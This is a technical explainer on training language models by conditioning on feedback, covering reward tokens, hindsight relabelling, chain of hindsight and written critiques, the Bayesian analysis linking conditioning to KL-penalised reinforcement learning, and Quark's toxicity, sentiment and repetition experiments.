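# Training Language Models on Good and Bad Outputs by Conditioning on Feedback

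## How can a model learn from outputs it should not imitate?

Feedback conditioning trains a language model on text of mixed quality. A person or a program evaluates each piece of text. The trainer then puts the evaluation in front of the text, as a label, an instruction or a written critique, and trains the model to produce the text given the evaluation. Both good and bad outputs stay in the training data. After training, the user supplies a favourable evaluation, and the model produces the kind of text that followed such evaluations in training.

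The idea came from reinforcement learning research around 2019, and researchers applied it to fine-tuning language models in 2022 and 2023. It is still in use, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that train or steer models with feedback in words, gives it its own category. Researchers still disagree about whether keeping the bad outputs helps, since a trainer could discard them and train only on the good ones, which takes less compute.

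### Why ordinary training copies mistakes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is then a product, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write as

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of this probability over a collection of texts. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats.

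Pretraining applies this objective to an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies it to a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions followed by answers. The objective does not account for quality, so training raises the probability of a wrong answer in the training set just as it would a right one. A model that perfectly fitted a set with 70% wrong answers would answer wrongly 70% of the time. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, blame this objective for the toxic and repetitive text that pretrained models sometimes produce.

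Evaluating the outputs does not solve the problem by itself, because SFT needs an example of what the model should have written, and a judge (the person, program or model that evaluates outputs) only gives a verdict on what the model did write. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2004 remark by Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich that, in general, "there is no way" to turn learning from verdicts entirely into supervised learning.

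The simplest method is good-only filtering, which discards the outputs the judge marked bad and runs SFT on the rest. It is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or filtered imitation. Training with an unlikelihood loss keeps the bad outputs and adds a term to the objective that lowers their probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to human preferences, then trains the model by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly on it.

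All of these methods have drawbacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, object that filtering uses only the successes. Unlikelihood training can damage the model's general ability to write, and adding it to SFT made results worse in dialogue tests by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*. Lu and colleagues point out that RLHF relies on additional models, which often double the number of parameters to train, and on special tricks to keep training stable.

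### One question, 100 answers

Suppose a trainer samples 100 answers from a model to the question "A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The judge, a short program that looks for 16:25, marks 30 answers good and 70 bad. The reference model is the model that wrote these answers, before any training on the feedback.

If 30 of 100 outputs are good and 70 are bad, good-only filtering trains on the 30 and deletes the 70. Feedback conditioning trains on all 100, with the word "good" or "bad" in front of each. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the context now includes the evaluation $c$, so the model learns $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$. After training, the user puts "good" in front of each new question. The trainer can stop after one round, which is offline training, or sample new answers from the trained model, have them judged and train again, which is online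 training.

Filtering and conditioning both train on the same 30 correct answers, so in a single offline round any advantage of conditioning has to come from the 70 wrong ones. Those should help because the same network produces answers under both labels, and most steps in the wrong answers here are correct. An answer based on a correct reading of the question that converts 95 minutes to 1 hour 35 but then has an addition error is still practice at most of the task. The label may also focus learning on the points where good and bad answers differ, such as the final addition, since it only helps prediction there. Conditioning can also use a harder question where all 100 answers are wrong, whereas filtering would leave nothing to train on.

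There are also reasons to doubt that training on the wrong answers is worthwhile. If the answers are of similar length, a pass over all 100 takes more than three times as much compute as a pass over the 30 correct ones, and the model uses part of its capacity to reproduce errors. The label may also have no effect on the output, in which case the method is ordinary imitation of a dataset that is 70% wrong.

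### Four ways to write the evaluation down

A feedback prefix is the label, instruction or critique placed before an output. The main methods differ mostly in the form of this prefix, and the train question illustrates the differences.

A reward token is a single new vocabulary item that stands for a range of scores. With a wrong answer, the training sequence is:

> *(lowest reward token)* A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15.

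Lu and colleagues sort a pool of outputs by score, divide it into groups of equal size, and assign each group a token. Their experiments on toxic text used five groups. With a pool of 100 answers with graded scores, each token would label 20 answers, and the top token would mean "among the best fifth of this pool". The answers in that fifth may or may not be good. When the model is in use, every prompt begins with the top token.

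Hindsight relabelling uses ordinary language and changes the instruction to fit the output:

> Generate a wrong answer to this problem. A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15.

Zhang and colleagues give the model the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A script then checks the answer, keeping the instruction if the answer is correct and replacing "correct" with "wrong" if it isn't. This makes the failed attempt a valid example of following the new instruction.

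Chain of hindsight puts a bad and a good answer into one sequence:

> A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? Bad: 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15. Good: 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:25.

The model thus predicts the good answer with the bad one already in its context. Liu and colleagues vary the wording and order with templates such as "a bad summary is" and "a better summary is". They apply no loss to the feedback words, so the model is not trained to predict "Bad" or "Good". At inference, the prompt contains only the positive cue. Liu and colleagues use the name "conditional SFT" only for the simpler method in which each training example has one feedback prefix and one output, and they describe Zhang and colleagues' relabelling method as a chain of length one.

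A written critique can carry more than a verdict:

> The conversion to hours is right, but the final addition is ten minutes short. A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this format and also encloses the critique in a pair of special markers. When prompting the trained model, the user writes the critique that the answer should earn. For a programming task, the user might write "The generated code is functionally correct, efficient, and compact". Luo, Liu and colleagues object to single scores because two very different outputs, one redundant but correct and the other compact but full of typos, might both score 0.8.

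*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes the choice of signal as a choice of how much to compress the feedback, from a whole critique to a single number. The survey also warns that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including incorrect ones. Its definition differs slightly from the example above, because the model reads a critique of a first attempt and then produces a revised answer. In the format of Luo and colleagues, the critique describes the answer that follows it.

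Developers can also add short labels to pretraining text. The sequence is then much like the one with the reward token, but with a web passage in place of the sampled answer.

### Where the idea came from

Relabelling comes from work on agents that pursue goals. Srivastava and colleagues credit Leslie Kaelbling with the original proposal, in 1993. Later papers on language models cite the version in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017). They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from the miss, yet the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. So their method stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal that the attempt did reach. They tested it on a toy problem in which an agent flips bits, one at a time, to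 match a target row of $n$ bits, and the reward shows only whether the row matches exactly. The standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved it up to 50.

The analogy with language is imperfect because it is less obvious how practice at producing wrong answers, which nobody wants, would help a model produce right ones. The places where a puck might land form a continuous range, and knowing how to hit one of them clearly helps with hitting the next.

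*CTRL* contributed the other idea, which was to write the condition into the text itself. Keskar and colleagues trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and started every training sequence with a control code that named its source, such as Wikipedia or Reviews. Further codes could make the condition more specific. Given the codes for a review, the model produced praise for a hair product after "Rating: 5.0" and a complaint about a flimsy case after "Rating: 1.0". The rating is close to a quality label, but it grades the product, and a one-star review can be well written. Later work kept the arrangement in which one model holds both kinds of text and the user picks between them with a prefix.

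In December 2019 two groups applied the same arrangement to reward. Reinforcement learning systems commonly predict how much reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead made reward an input, as part of a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and had the system predict the action. Any stretch of past behaviour is then a correct example of obeying a command to get the reward it produced in the time it took. Every pair of time steps marks off a stretch, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples.

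The agents that Srivastava and colleagues built on this plan could compete with established algorithms on some tasks. To push learning towards high returns, the agents trained on a memory that kept only the best episodes so far, so a finished agent might not reliably follow commands for low returns. Because this method combined conditioning with a good deal of filtering, we can't tell from the agents' scores how much the conditioning contributed.

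Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm. They argued that actions that lead to mediocre results are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions). To keep the network from ignoring the target reward, they multiplied a representation of it into each intermediate layer instead of just adding it to the inputs, which improved results substantially. They reported that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

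*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought conditioning on reward to a language-model architecture. It trained a GPT-style model to predict actions from a sequence of returns, states and actions, where each return is the total reward still to come. To use the model, an operator prompts it with a desired return, and a program subtracts each reward from that return as the agent earns it. In one example, the model trained only on random walks through a graph but produced shortest paths when prompted with the highest possible return. In the paper's comparisons, imitating only the best episodes often worked about as well. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents imitation of the top $k$% of attempts and conditioning on reward together, under the heading "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

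Lu and colleagues name both Decision Transformer and CTRL's control codes as inspirations for their reward tokens. A robot collects rewards step by step, so its target has to shrink as it goes. In their text setting, the model receives a single score for its complete output, so they could simplify the target to one token at the start.

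## What does the model learn when it is conditioned on a good evaluation?

The same mathematics applies to reward tokens, relabelled instructions and written critiques. Given a favourable prefix, a perfectly trained model writes the same outputs as the reference model, but more often writes the ones the judge tends to approve. It does not pick out the best output. With unlimited data and only two labels, it learns nothing more than it would from training only on the good outputs.

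### Reweighting the reference model

From here on, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output and $c$ the feedback on that output. Each training example arises in two steps. The reference model writes $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the judge then gives feedback $c$ with probability $p_{\text{judge}}(c\mid x,y)$. The chance of getting this output together with this feedback is the product of the two. Dividing by the total chance of the feedback, summed over every output that could have earned it, gives the distribution of outputs among the examples that carry the label $c$:

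$$p^*(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(c\mid x,y')}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Luo and colleagues derive it for written critiques, but the derivation doesn't depend on the form of the feedback. We treat the judge's response as probabilistic because people disagree about quality, and a language model acting as judge may respond differently each time. If the judge is a program that checks arithmetic, the probability of a given response is always 0 or 1.

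Suppose a user asks for a summary, and the reference model can write only three, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The judge approves of them with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each summary gives 0.18, 0.20 and 0.03. These add up to 0.41, the overall probability that the judge approves of the reference model's summary. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives the distribution after conditioning.

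| | A | B | C | Chance of a good verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Conditioned on "good" | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| After a second round | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Conditioning raises the chance of a good verdict from 0.41 to 0.60, but the most likely output is still B, a mediocre summary that the judge usually rejects. This is because the reference model writes B 2.5 times as often as A, which outweighs the judge being 2.25 times as likely to approve of A. Always choosing the model's most probable answer therefore gives B both before and after training.

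Good outputs that the reference model rarely writes also stay rare. The judge's probability cannot exceed 1, so in this example conditioning can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4. A flawless summary that the reference model wrote once in 1,000 attempts would now come up about once in 410, and one that it never wrote would still never appear.

### How training finds this distribution

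The trainer does not need to evaluate the formula, or even to know the judge's probabilities. Ordinary maximum likelihood training on triples of prompt, feedback and output is enough. It maximises the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Among the triples that share a prompt $x$ and feedback $c$, the outputs follow $p^*(y\mid x,c)$, so their average is

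$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]=-H(p^*)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how varied the outputs are and does not depend on the model's parameters. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Training can therefore improve the average only by bringing the model closer to $p^*$, and the best possible model matches it exactly. This holds only for feedback that occurs in the data, because no training example shows what should follow any other prefix.

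The judge sees finished outputs, whereas the model has to choose one token at a time. Applying Bayes' rule to a single token gives

$$p^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i},c)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\frac{P(c\mid x,y_{\le i})}{P(c\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

The fraction compares the chance of getting feedback $c$ after the token is written with the chance before it, assuming the reference model writes the rest. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the same expression for agents that choose actions.

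For the question about the train that leaves at 14:50, suppose the reference model converts 95 minutes correctly 50% of the time, and gets the addition right in 60% of those cases. Then 30% of its answers are correct. A correct conversion raises the chance of a good verdict from 30% to 60%, so the conditioned model doubles the probability of that step, from 50% to 100%. Tokens that don't affect the verdict keep the same probability.

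### The link to reinforcement learning

RLHF systems usually maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring output every time, which in the example means always writing A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and link it to the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen in translation, summarisation and dialogue. With the penalty, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. They interpret this as a Bayesian posterior in which the reward supplies the evidence.

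The posterior for a good verdict is the special case where the reward is $\log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ and $\beta$ is 1, because the exponential then cancels the logarithm. Luo and colleagues prove this in one line. Let $Z$ be the reference model's overall chance of a good verdict, 0.41 in the example. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{judge}}=Z\,p^*$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,p^*\big),$$

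which is highest when $\pi$ equals $p^*$. The three summaries show how strong the pull of the reference model is. On this objective the conditioned distribution scores $\log 0.41$, or about −0.89. Leaving the model unchanged scores −1.17, and always writing A scores −1.71, the worst of the three, even though A has by far the best chance of approval.

The two kinds of training share an optimum but measure distance from it in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$, which grows when the model writes things that are unlikely under the target distribution. Maximum likelihood reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows when the model gives too little probability to things that are likely under the target. Luo and colleagues choose maximum likelihood because a trainer can collect critiques from people but can't calculate the probability that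 a person would have written a given critique. The direction wouldn't matter if the model could fit the target perfectly, but it does matter for real models. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) reports evidence that the two directions balance alignment and diversity differently. Korbak also notes that RLHF amounts to conditioning only in the limit, and that it is a stronger claim to say that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditional models.

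When the judge is a reliable program, there are no mediocre answers for conditioning to preserve. Wrong answers can't get a good verdict, so conditioning removes them and keeps the correct ones in the same relative proportions. If two thirds of the correct answers to the train question converted the minutes to hours first, two thirds of the conditioned model's answers will too. Luo and colleagues point out that this distribution also maximizes accuracy when there is no KL penalty, though many other distributions would do equally well, including one that always gives the same correct answer.

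### What another round adds

If the trainer samples the new outputs for online training with "good" in front of each prompt, each round multiplies an output's probability by the judge's approval once more. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y)^k,$$

a form that Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, use to study where the process leads. In the example, A overtakes B in the second round, and the chance of a good verdict reaches 0.73. The formula also matches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=1/k$, so a second round has the same effect as halving the penalty. A trainer who uses RLHF can choose $\beta$ directly, while one who uses conditioning can lower it only by running more rounds.

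Brun and Sun prove that the process converges to the best outputs that the reference model could already write. Their bound guarantees that eight rounds bring the three-summary example to within 0.01 of the maximum, 0.9, and a direct calculation shows that six are enough. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already proved convergence for the same update, under another name, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). Both results assume that every round is exact, but training a neural network on a finite sample doesn't guarantee this.

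Progress is slow when outputs are almost equally likely to be judged good. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the example of a model that chooses equally often between two options, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible improvement. Repeating this would take about 230 rounds to give the better option 99% of the probability.

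Russo shows that the relative gain from one round equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their mean. For the three summaries this is 0.0769/0.1681, or 46%, which accounts for the rise from 0.41 to 0.60. Since a variance is never negative, exact conditioning can't lower the chance of the verdict it conditions on, and it fails by hardly changing the model. Russo also proves that the gain equals the $\chi^2$ divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. A trainer could therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the old and new models on existing outputs, without collecting new verdicts. It is an open question how well this works when training is inexact.

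The guarantee applies when success means the same thing for every attempt. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that labeling every attempt with whatever outcome it reached, then imitating it, does not necessarily improve an agent. A simple modification restores the guarantee under some assumptions.

### Why filtering leads to the same place

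Consider a judge with two labels, "good" and "bad". Good-only filtering keeps an output with probability $p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ and deletes it otherwise. The reference model wrote that output with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so its share of the surviving outputs is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p_{\text{judge}}(\text{good}\mid x,y')}=p^*(y\mid x,\text{good}).$$

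A model that fits its SFT data perfectly reproduces the distribution of that data. With unlimited data, filtering and conditioning on "good" therefore produce identical models. In the example with three summaries, about 200 of 1,000 samples are A, 500 are B and 300 are C. The judge approves 180, 200 and 30 of them, respectively, so A, B and C make up 44%, 49% and 7% of the 410 approved samples, the same percentages as before.

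The training loss for conditioning shows what happens to the bad outputs. It is a sum of two parts:

$$-\sum_{\text{good outputs}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\text{good})\;-\sum_{\text{bad outputs}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\text{bad}).$$

The first part is the same as the loss for filtering, except for the extra word in the context. If a separate network handled each label, the second part, including the 70 wrong answers to the train question, would have no effect on the network for "good", however small the dataset was. Bad outputs can change what the model writes after "good" only through parameters that the two labels share.

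Real models share nearly all their parameters between labels, and real datasets are finite, so conditioning may still do better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the two methods for agents that learn from recorded attempts. Conditioning has more attempts to learn from, but the conditioned model has to represent behaviour at every level of reward, which may take a larger model and cancel some of the benefit. They expect conditioning to do better if the low-scoring attempts still contain useful information about how to act, which seems plausible for wrong answers whose steps are mostly right. But their argument compares upper limits on each method's error, so it doesn't prove that either method does better.

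Filtering and conditioning can still have the same target distribution when feedback is graded. If five reward tokens each label a fifth of the outputs, training only on the top fifth has the same target distribution as conditioning on the top token. But filtering requires the trainer to choose a threshold before training, while a conditioned model leaves that choice to the user.

The formula may not apply when a user combines praise from different critiques. Suppose the judge describes some outputs as "correct but long-winded" and others as "concise but wrong", and the user asks for "correct and concise". If no output earned that critique, the denominator in the formula is zero and $p^*$ is undefined. Filtering the data for that critique would leave nothing to train on. The conditioned model will still write something, based on what it learned about the words from other critiques. Luo and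 colleagues hope for an effect like the one in image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate captions about bananas and surfers. The formula neither predicts nor rules out this effect, so only experiments can show how reliable the effect is.

### When a high target misleads

With numerical scores, a user can set a target higher than any score in the training data. If the best episode in the data returned 10, nothing in training determines how an agent should respond to a target of 20. Reward tokens avoid this problem because the top token always labels some of the data. But in experiments with quality labels in pretraining, the top label wasn't always the best one to use.

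Conditioning on a target return can also give poor results when that return does occur in the data. Suppose an agent played safe in 100 episodes and earned 5 every time. In another 100 episodes it gambled, earning 10 in ten of them and nothing in the other 90, for an average of 1. Every episode that returned 10 was a gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 always gambles and earns 1 on average. A model that imitated all 200 episodes would average 3, and one that always played safe would earn 5.

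Filtering has the same flaw, since keeping only the episodes that return 10 keeps the same ten lucky gambles. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that the selected episodes make it look as if gambles always win. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

Russo's guarantee holds here only if read narrowly. Conditioning on a return of 10 doubles the chance of getting 10, from 5% to 10%, but it lowers the average return, which the user presumably cares about, from 3 to 1.

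Brandfonbrener and colleagues set out conditions under which an agent does earn what it is told to earn. Their first condition is coverage: from any starting point, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts must achieve the target return. They also require near-determinism, meaning that at each step the environment departs from a fixed response with probability at most $\epsilon$. Finally, the operator has to subtract each reward from the target as the agent earns it, as in Decision Transformer. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, then even with unlimited data the average return can fall short of the target by as much as, but no more than,

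$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

up to a constant factor in the worst cases. When nothing depends on luck, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the agent hits any target that occurs in the data. When luck does play a part, rare targets are the dangerous ones, because a small $\alpha$ multiplies the effect of $\epsilon$. In the gambling example, rescaled so that the top return is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The limit comes to 2.2, which is no guarantee at all when the shortfall can't exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.9.

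Poor coverage is a problem even when outcomes involve no luck, because datasets are finite. In one deterministic example from the same paper, learning to prefer the better opening move takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also simulated an agent moving a point around a plane. The agent earned 1 for each step in a goal region and lost 1 for each step in a "ring of fire" around it. The data came from random walks, most of which lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal, and the conditioned agents failed to learn behaviour with a positive return. They performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

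The same difficulty can arise with long answers. If an answer needs 20 correct steps and the reference model gets each one right half the time, about one sample in a million is correct throughout. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that agents conditioned on total return can't do this in general.

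To reduce the effect of luck, Russo suggests labeling each return good or bad at random, with the probability of "good" proportional to the return. In the gambling example, safe episodes would be labeled good half the time and gambles that paid off would always be labeled good, giving about 50 good safe episodes and 10 good gambles. A model conditioned on "good" would then play safe five times out of six and earn about 4.3 on average, less than the 5 available but more than the 3 from plain imitation.

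Conditioning on a high threshold can still beat this cautious labelling. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One was steady and averaged 0.9, while the other 99 were erratic and averaged 0.5. Moderately high thresholds worked better than random verdicts because only the steady option cleared them reliably. But thresholds above a certain point favoured the erratic options, and performance fell below that of the original behaviour.

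Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on an average return instead of the return of a single episode. They prove that an agent can reliably achieve a target only if reaching it is statistically independent of the environment's randomness. Their method, ESPER, trains one network to sort episodes into clusters and another to predict the environment's next state with the help of the cluster label. The first network adjusts the clusters until the label no longer improves the second network's predictions, so that each cluster reflects the agent's actions and not luck. Each episode's feedback prefix is then the average return of its cluster. For the 200 episodes above, ideal clusters would separate safe play, with an average return of 5, from gambling, with an average return of 1, and conditioning on the highest available target would lead to safe play.

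On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for ordinary conditioning on returns and 70% for Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of actions. Ordinary conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

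Language models are less exposed to this kind of luck than game-playing agents. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, and Russo shows that when steps are deterministic like this, a model that closely fits the successful examples also performs well in use. Luck can still come from a user's replies, web search results or the judge. Suppose a joke earns 10 out of 10 from one rater in ten and 0 from everyone else, while a plain answer earns 5 from everyone. With one rating per answer, the prefix "10 out of 10" would produce only jokes. Labeling each answer with the average of several ratings would largely remove the problem, but it would mean more work for the raters.

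## How do reward tokens steer a model's outputs?

Human ratings are noisy and expensive, so Lu and colleagues scored outputs automatically, for example with a toxicity classifier. Their method, Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning), is an online form of feedback conditioning with one reward token per output. In 2022 it slightly outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at making GPT-2 less toxic. Later methods replaced the single token with several scores. Reward tokens are still used in 2026, mostly as part of larger reinforcement learning systems.

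### Quark step by step

The reference model first writes a continuation for every training prompt, and the judge scores each one. These outputs form a pool. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Sort the whole pool by score and cut it into $K$ equal groups (quantiles), with tokens from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
2. Train the model to predict each output from its prompt and its token.
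3. Put $r_K$ in front of the training prompts, sample new outputs from the updated model, score them and add them to the pool.

The training step draws equally often from every quantile. If $D_k$ is the part of the pool with token $r_k$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big].$$

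The first term is the usual conditional likelihood. The second penalizes divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position. RLHF systems usually estimate this divergence from the sampled tokens alone, which is noisier.

The sorting replaces the value function in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Lu and colleagues used as their main baseline. The value function is an additional network trained to predict an output's score, and PPO reinforces outputs that score higher than predicted. Without this comparison, the size of the updates would vary too much for stable training. Quark instead compares each output with the rest of the pool. Only the order of the scores matters, not whether they spread from 0 to 1 or cluster between 0.97 and 0.99. The standard for the top token rises as better outputs enter the pool, so an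 output in the best quantile in one round may drop to the second-best in the next.

A drawback of sorting is that the quantiles rank outputs to all prompts together, whereas a value function predicts a score for each prompt. Continuations of harmless prompts may fill the top group even if they are poorly written, in which case the token reflects the prompt as much as the quality of the continuation.

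### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

For the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with five quantiles on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to elicit offensive text. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a Google service. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts and recorded the highest toxicity score among the 25. They also measured perplexity as a rough indicator of fluency. Perplexity is lower when a larger model, here GPT-2 XL, assigns the text a higher probability.

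| | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic output in 25 tries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Quark and PPO both removed most of the toxicity, and Quark did less damage to fluency. The toxicity scores come from the same service that supplied the training signal, so they could overstate the improvement. When human raters compared the two methods on these prompts, they judged each less toxic in 12% of comparisons and called the rest ties. They found Quark more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO more fluent in 18%. On creative writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, they found Quark less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO less toxic in 8%.

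The goal of the second experiment was to reverse the sentiment of a text. After negative prompts, GPT-2 never produced a positive continuation, while PPO did so 43% of the time and Quark 47%. After positive prompts, the share of positive continuations fell from 99% with GPT-2 to 32% with PPO and 28% with Quark.

The third experiment trained the smallest GPT-2 model to avoid repeating itself. Quark's training signal was a diversity score, calculated by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were unique. Quark raised this score from 0.04 to 0.35, while unlikelihood training, which penalizes repeated tokens, reached 0.61 and the two methods together reached 0.67. Human ratings of overall quality, out of 5, were 1.96 for ordinary training, 2.77 for Quark, 3.00 for unlikelihood training and 3.87 for the combination. It makes sense that penalizing individual tokens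 worked better here, because a single score for a whole passage doesn't identify the repeated words.

### Did the low-reward samples help?

In the toxicity task runs below, Lu and colleagues varied how the model sampled new outputs and which quantiles it trained on. All figures are for validation prompts.

| New outputs sampled with | Trained on | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
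| Top token (standard Quark) | All quantiles | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Top token | Best quantile | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| No token | Best quantile | 0.263 | 14.19 |
| Random token | All quantiles | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original GPT-2, no token | All quantiles | 0.291 | 12.53 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the lower four quantiles. Including them made the outputs more toxic but much more fluent. It also made the text more varied, with a ratio of unique two-word sequences to text length of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best quantile alone. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the small top group. If so, the low-reward samples acted mainly as extra examples of ordinary English, and a stronger KL penalty might have had the same effect. Raising the penalty in standard Quark lowered perplexity and slightly increased toxicity, but Lu and colleagues did not try this with the best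 quantile alone.

The third row is the closest to good-only filtering, and standard Quark beat it on both measures. But the third row is hard to reconcile with the second. A token that appears in front of every training example can't distinguish good outputs from bad, so the two runs on the best quantile should have had almost the same results. Lu and colleagues don't explain why their toxicity differs by more than a factor of two, and they didn't repeat their runs often enough to give confidence intervals. Depending on which of the two runs we treat as filtering, conditioning is either better on both measures or more fluent but somewhat more toxic.

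The last two rows show that sampling under the top token matters. Training on the original model's outputs reduced toxicity only to 0.291, which fits the theoretical result that repeated conditioning keeps improving the model. Using more quantiles also reduced toxicity, because the top token covered a smaller, better share of the pool, but it made the language slightly worse. The KL penalty had little effect at its usual setting. Removing it changed toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29.

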